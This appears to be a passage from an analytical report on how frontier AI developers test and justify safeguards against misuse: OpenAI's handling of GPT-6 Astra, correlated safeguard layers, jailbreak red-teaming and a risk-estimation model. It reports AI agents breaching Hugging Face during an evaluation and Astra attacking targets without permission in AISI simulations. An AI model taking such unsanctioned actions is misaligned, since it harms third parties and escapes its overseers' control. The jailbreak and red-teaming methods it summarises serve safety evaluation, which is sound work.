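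Anthropic replies that it could not have kept the old promise on its own. That is a good reason to drop the promise, but a weaker reason to make the Roadmap's goals non-binding, since Anthropic describes those goals as achievable. Still, outsiders may learn more from a frank Risk Report than from the company's claim to have met a standard it interprets for itself. That depends largely on whether Anthropic reports embarrassing gaps, so it matters who reviews the report and when.

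### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may release a model with "High" capability only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, the test also applies during development. For each way the harm could happen, staff choose safeguards, how to measure each one and the level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

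The advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so the standard can change. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

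For the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified these as of April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, the company announced on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has Critical abilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules.

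OpenAI was already dealing with another problem, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company meant to release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, and estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation needed for the monitored work.

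OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards passed the test. It released the model on 3 September.

Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. In August it published concrete requirements for isolation, monitoring and security testing, and it stopped a good deal of work at considerable cost. But it continued smaller-scale work while still putting those requirements in place, and it did not present them as the missing Critical standard. The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI describes something closer to a slowdown with some pauses.

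### What OpenAI published about Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's analysis of cyber misuse starts from three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. The company relies on refusals, real-time monitors, action against accounts and restricted access to prevent them. The 91.5 percent refusal rate on jailbreak prompts measures only the refusals, not the other three safeguards.

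Red-teaming the whole system gives better evidence. OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing, and none of the cyber ones produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This benchmark uses 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and Astra scores 100 percent on it with the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders. Automated searches then found new jailbreaks that did get help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 chip-hours, or about 23 years on a single A100 chip. Four private firms also attacked the system and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model.

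These results make it likely that a casual attacker would fail. They are weaker evidence that the well-resourced actors in OpenAI's scenarios would fail, because OpenAI did not publish how long the firms worked or what lesser jailbreaks they found. More importantly, the framework calls for a level that each safeguard must reach, but OpenAI's public summary gives results without those levels. Readers can therefore see that Astra is harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what result would have made OpenAI withhold it. OpenAI explains that it kept some details internal because they might help attackers, but it is less clear how publishing the required levels would help them.

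Much of the case also depends on giving the public less than the full model. The monitors block users without special access from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from chaining exploits. Even with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access for verified defenders, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

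OpenAI's aim in biology resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI also expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". Both "meaningful friction" and "significant obstacles" are less demanding standards than Karnofsky's, under which a determined actor "would reliably fail".

By then, OpenAI had decided to replace the framework under which it released Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said that the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still sorts its capability tests by the High and Critical levels, and OpenAI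 does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

### A ceiling of one in twenty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a number instead. In the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, it made release conditional on a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

A model can clearly fail to meet a numerical limit. It is hard to think of a test result that would force a company to admit that its obstacles were not "significant" or that it had not minimised a risk "sufficiently". Setting the limit in advance also leaves the company less room to reinterpret its promise after seeing the results.

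But whether a model stays under a ceiling can depend on the queries chosen. GPT-6 Astra's results would be more than three times xAI's ceiling on SecureBio's BioTIER test and far below it on OpenAI's own severe biology prompts.

A limit on the average answer rate also does not show how a model fails. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of answering any restricted question each time a user asks it. A user who wants answers to 20 questions will need about 400 requests to get them all. Now suppose a model always answers one question in 20 and never answers the other 19. The same user will get only one answer, however often they ask. Both models answer 5 percent of restricted queries, but only the first would give useful help with a weapons project. A low answer rate on plainly worded questions does not rule out a jailbreak either, and FAR.AI's testers did jailbreak xAI's Grok 4.5.

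A better ceiling would specify the attacker's skill and number of attempts as well as the queries, which someone other than the developer would choose. It would still limit only what the model reveals and would not estimate the remaining risk.

### Whether two layers stop 99 percent

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on several layers of safeguards to make up for the weaknesses of each one. Two layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts will together stop 99 percent only if they fail independently, so that the second stops 90 percent of the attempts that get past the first.

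Let *a* and *b* be the shares of attempts that the two layers miss, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

When *a* and *b* are both 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.3, the two layers stop 96.3 percent of attempts, and with a correlation of 0.5 they stop 94.5 percent. If they always miss the same attempts, they stop 90 percent and the second layer adds nothing. (If each layer tended to catch what the other missed, *ρ* would be negative and the pair would do better than 99 percent.)

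Failures of the different safeguards are probably somewhat correlated. A company bases both its refusal training and its classifiers on its own view of what is dangerous, so a threat that nobody there has thought of may get past both. Account monitoring often starts from a classifier's alarm, so a jailbreak that triggers no alarm may never reach a reviewer. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on what the model writes there, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Attackers also increase the correlation, because they keep searching until they find an attack that gets past every layer, which they can then reuse.

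Some components that look like extra layers don't give a developer an extra chance to stop an attack. In OpenAI's misuse monitoring, fast classifiers pass suspicious text to a slower model, which decides whether to block it, so a harmful exchange gets through if *either* stage misses it. If each stage caught 90 percent of harmful exchanges and their errors were independent, the two together would catch only 81 percent.

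Developers have published little evidence on whether their safeguards fail independently. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but gives no measured correlation. Cunningham and colleagues compared errors, though only on a fixed set of attacks, and found that Anthropic's text classifiers shared more mistakes with each other than with an activation probe. In the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, the model's own refusals failed but the production safeguards held.

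In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues protected a model with classifiers on both requests and answers. The ordinary attacks they tried never succeeded on a set of clearly catastrophic requests, but an attack designed against the whole pipeline succeeded on 71 percent of them. Their system was a research prototype and probably weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so the 71 percent figure does not carry over to Claude or Astra. But the result shows that multiplying the layers' miss rates from ordinary attacks can be badly misleading.

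Developers could avoid assuming that the two layers fail independently by measuring how often the second layer misses attempts that got past the first. Multiplying that rate by the first layer's miss rate gives the share of attempts that get past both, even if the layers' failures are correlated. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a similar test, which would run its offline monitors on bounty participants to see how many of the successful jailbreakers the monitors would identify. Anthropic's public report doesn't give a result.

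### What the law adds, and who may check

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that don't. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and report to the European Commission's AI Office on how each model stays within it.

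OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If OpenAI published those conditions, outsiders would have a better idea of what counts as failure.

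Neither California law nor the EU code sets a fixed limit on how easily users can elicit dangerous help. Both largely hold a company to criteria it wrote itself, so a company that makes a vague promise faces less risk than one that commits to a limit of one in 20.

Few outsiders can check a developer's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself under the AI Act. Anthropic appoints its reviewers, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many models before release, though not always with their safeguards on. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results describe the models' cyber abilities rather than how well the safeguards contain them.

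An outside test can still contradict a developer's account. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra did not try to attack off-limits systems in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets without permission in the institute's own simulations, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differed, AISI had turned off the classifiers that should block such attacks, and no malicious user was involved. But OpenAI had counted Astra's own restraint as one reason to consider the release safe. AISI ran its test before the release and published the result 25 days after it.

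## From red-team results to an estimate of risk

Phrases such as "significant obstacles" and "meaningful friction" describe how hard a model is to misuse, but not how much harm would still happen. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could estimate this harm from red-teaming results. The team included researchers from the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

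The example follows five steps that the AI Security Institute recommended in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The description should cover the safeguards that keep attackers off the system, those that stop attackers who get on it, and the maintenance that keeps both working.

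The result is a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as an argument showing that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a model behind an API therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe once its weights are released.

### Six premises

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. By a novice they mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a slightly poorer person than the graduate in Karnofsky's example. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, called *T*, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money. In simplified form, the argument has six premises:

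1. The assistant can push the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
2. Real novices would need at least as much effort to evade the safeguards as the red-team results suggest.
3. The uplift model, which turns that effort into expected harm, does not underestimate the harm.
4. The model's estimate for the coming month is below *T*.
5. If the estimate rises towards *T*, the developer brings it down within a month.
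6. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

To support the second premise, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates from them.

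Constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to the hours they have spent. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The timing of repairs needs a similar adjustment. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. In that time, a tester with a working jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests, whereas experts judge that a novice would benefit from no more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three fulfilled requests.

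### Turning hours into expected deaths

The uplift model compares a world that has the guarded assistant with a world that has no assistant. In each world, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year (those lasting more than two weeks), *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The uplift is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

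The red-team results affect only *p*. Suppose a novice can make use of *Q* answers a day, so that *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model, and let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. Then

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

For example, a novice who needs 60 answers and gets three a day would take 20 days with a model that has no safeguards. If evading safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 40 as they would have had on day 20 without them. The safeguards reduce the risk because some people will have given up by then.

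Clymer and colleagues print only the formulas and a graph in their paper, and put the input values for their example on a companion website. Published figures from a similar model can show how the formula behaves. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

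Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0 percent with an unguarded assistant and 0.15 percent with no assistant. The remaining values are invented: ten attempts a year, five months per attempt on average, and one day lost to the safeguards for every day of useful help. If the chance of success is proportional to the useful time spent, the safeguards halve the risk from 1.0 to 0.5 percent. Subtracting the 0.15 percent risk that exists without the assistant leaves 0.35 percentage points, or about 4,900 added deaths a year, compared with 12,000 without safeguards.

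The last column shows what happens to the 4,900 if one input doubles and the rest stay the same.

| Input | Value | Added deaths a year if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 9,900 |
| Time spent on an attempt | 5 months | 9,900 |
| Deaths per success | 1.4 million | 9,900 |
| Chance of success in that time, no assistant | 0.015% | 2,800 |
| Chance of success in that time, unguarded assistant | 0.1% | 12,000 |
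| Days lost to safeguards per useful day | 1 | 2,600 |

The chance of success with the assistant has the largest effect, because the uplift is the difference between two risks, and doubling the larger one more than doubles the difference. But the table misleadingly treats every input as equally uncertain. An expert who has the success rate wrong by a factor of two could easily have the number of attempts wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten as well.

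The shape of the success curve matters more than any of the doublings. If the chance of success grew with the square of the time spent, people who lost half their time would lose three-quarters of their chance of success. The same safeguards would then leave about 1,400 added deaths instead of 4,900. This shape would be very hard to measure for an attack that almost nobody has carried out.

With the straight-line curve, the added risk is 1.0/(1 + *k*) − 0.15 percentage points, where *k* is the number of days lost per useful day. This gives the developer a target for its red team. If *T* were 1,000 deaths a year, the safeguards would have to cost attackers at least three and a half days for each day of help. At about 5.7 days, the assistant adds nothing, because jailbreaking it takes as long as it saves. (Beyond that point the formula gives a negative uplift, which makes no sense, since an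 attacker could simply stop using the assistant.)

### What 300 failures show

If a red team finds nothing, the developer has no evasion time to put into the model and can only estimate an upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1 percent after 300 failed attempts.

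An attacker who can try many times could still get through at a success rate that low. The bound also depends on what the developer counts as an attempt. If 30 testers made ten attempts each and the developer wants to know what share of *people* would get through, *n* is 30 and the bound is about 10 percent.

Testing alone also cannot establish very low rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same statistical rule, demonstrating this in the air would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore have to combine tests of the parts with a model of how an accident would happen, and the uplift model is an early attempt to do the same for misuse.

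Inventive attackers break both of the assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule. Their attempts aren't independent, because they learn from failures and tell each other what works. The test attempts also aren't representative of real attacks, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed and may use methods nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that, for its leaderboard, FAR.AI combined public jailbreaks with a few of its own and tried roughly 1,500 of the combinations on leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. If they had been a random sample of everything attackers would try, 1,500 failed attempts would put the success rate below 0.2 percent. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, and it treats its test as a minimum standard.

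The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, so FAR.AI and the institute may not have tested identical systems. The institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar methods.

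### How long experts need

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a more informative measure than a pass-or-fail test, which every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested would fail. The universal jailbreaks in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* elicited forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards, but the time experts needed to find them varied enormously.

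| Model | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | Cyber misuse | Within hours, for some |

For the ten-minute result, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new attack. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. It also reports that the institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

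The biology and cyber figures aren't directly comparable. The institute has generally found cyber and other subjects easier to jailbreak than biology, so six hours on cyber may well represent progress. The institute does not appear to have published a time for GPT-6 Astra, and nobody can convert OpenAI's 91.5 percent refusal rate for that model into hours of work.

The hours needed to find a jailbreak can be used directly in the uplift model, but their effect depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. Someone who works full-time for five months puts in about 800 hours. If they spend seven of those finding a jailbreak that then keeps working, they lose less than 1 percent of their time, and the added deaths in the example are close to 12,000. If the developer instead closes each jailbreak within a day, and finding the next one takes another seven hours, the attacker loses nearly a working day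 for every day of help, which roughly corresponds to the value of 1 in the earlier table. Fixing jailbreaks quickly may therefore reduce the risk more than making the first one harder to find. But the developer has to notice a jailbreak to fix it, and an attacker who keeps one private has good reason to use it sparingly to avoid detection.

The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but this reduces the risk only if novices have to develop the attack themselves. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as automation improves. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cost could be a better measure for automated attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.

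Developers can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak. In data from a public red-teaming competition, the institute found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes most of the rest to how much work the developer puts into defending the model, so each new model's resistance has to be measured separately.

### Rating what a jailbreak gives away

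Two jailbreaks that take equally long to find can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. The severity scale that Anthropic has proposed, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, is meant to capture such differences. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
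- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works roughly like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities. Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that provides no capability gain could still look serious from its other three scores, so the scale assigns it CJS-0 directly.

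A jailbreak's rating also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

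The scale overlaps with the uplift model. Capability gain corresponds to the difference between an attacker's chances with and without the assistant, while discoverability and ease of weaponisation help determine the evasion time. But the scale doesn't account for the number of people who might attack, so a developer can't add up the ratings of its open jailbreaks to estimate expected harm. The scale is also an early draft that covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic has asked for criticism of it.

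### Objections to the premises

Red-teamers might be less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Testers would also be able to see whether each answer was correct, which a novice usually can't. These measures make it likely that a tester is better than the average novice, which is all the safety case requires. That may not be enough if novices can copy or buy a better attacker's jailbreak.

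They propose letting the testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a novice could, and continuing to test after release. The developer would also buy jailbreaks if the price fell to something a novice might pay. This seems a sound approach to jailbreaks that are for sale. But testers aren't allowed to break the law, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement about illegal methods.

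The evidence also has to come from a model that behaves in the test as it will in use. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to show this again for each more capable model.

Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* acknowledges that experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers, and such attempts are too rare to count with confidence. The same difficulty arises in cybersecurity. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, another report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, relied partly on a small pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. It concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop elite exploits, worms that damage data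 could plausibly cost billions of dollars more a year. The respondents' median estimate of total expected damage rose by a factor of two to five.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by reporting a ratio. In the worked example, the guarded assistant raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.5 percent, a factor of 3.3. The number of attempts and the deaths per success appear in both figures and cancel out. But a ratio isn't enough to judge whether the risk is acceptable, because tripling a negligible risk may not matter.

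The cancellation also depends on the number of attempts being the same with and without the assistant, as the uplift model assumes. But people may be more willing to make an attempt if they expect expert help. If the guarded assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, the yearly risk would rise to 1.0 percent and the added deaths to 12,000. An assistant without safeguards would add the same number of deaths if the number of attempts did not change.

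Publishing a universal jailbreak could reduce everyone's evasion time at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by making all the safeguards fail on one day, while attempts were already under way. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed *T*, so a developer that acted within one month would be in time. If the developer can't repair the safeguards, it can still restrict access to the assistant.

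The three-month figure depends on the assumption that novices make slow progress at first. With the straight-line curve in the worked example, each day of help adds the same chance of success, so the risk would jump to its new level immediately. Clymer and colleagues recognise that one month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Many cyberattacks are probably threats of this kind. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

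The first and last premises get less attention in the paper but could also fail. Limiting the case to one route is reasonable only if experts have correctly judged that no other route matters. Clymer and colleagues concede that the case is hard to make when there are many routes, or when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. They argue that the safeguards will stay in place because of the developer's policies and because no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. But safeguards can be missing without an outsider removing them, as when one of Anthropic's channels went 11 months without bioweapon classifiers.

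A developer that wants to release its model also chooses most of the inputs. Suppose it assumes three attempts a year instead of ten, and two days lost to the safeguards instead of one. Both assumptions would be easy to defend, and together they reduce the estimate from 4,900 added deaths to about 780, which is low enough for the assistant to pass a threshold of 1,000.

Clymer and colleagues propose that experts choose values that err towards overstating the risk. They call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs, because critics can then dispute a particular number and recalculate the result, which they can't do with a mere claim that the remaining risk is low. But if every input is pessimistic, the overstatements multiply, and Clymer and colleagues warn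 that an overcautious model could raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore how to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess it, and sees value in developers sharing their full justification with outsiders and publishing a redacted version. Outsiders could also supply some of the inputs to the estimate, because a developer knows its own safeguards best but has no special knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded.
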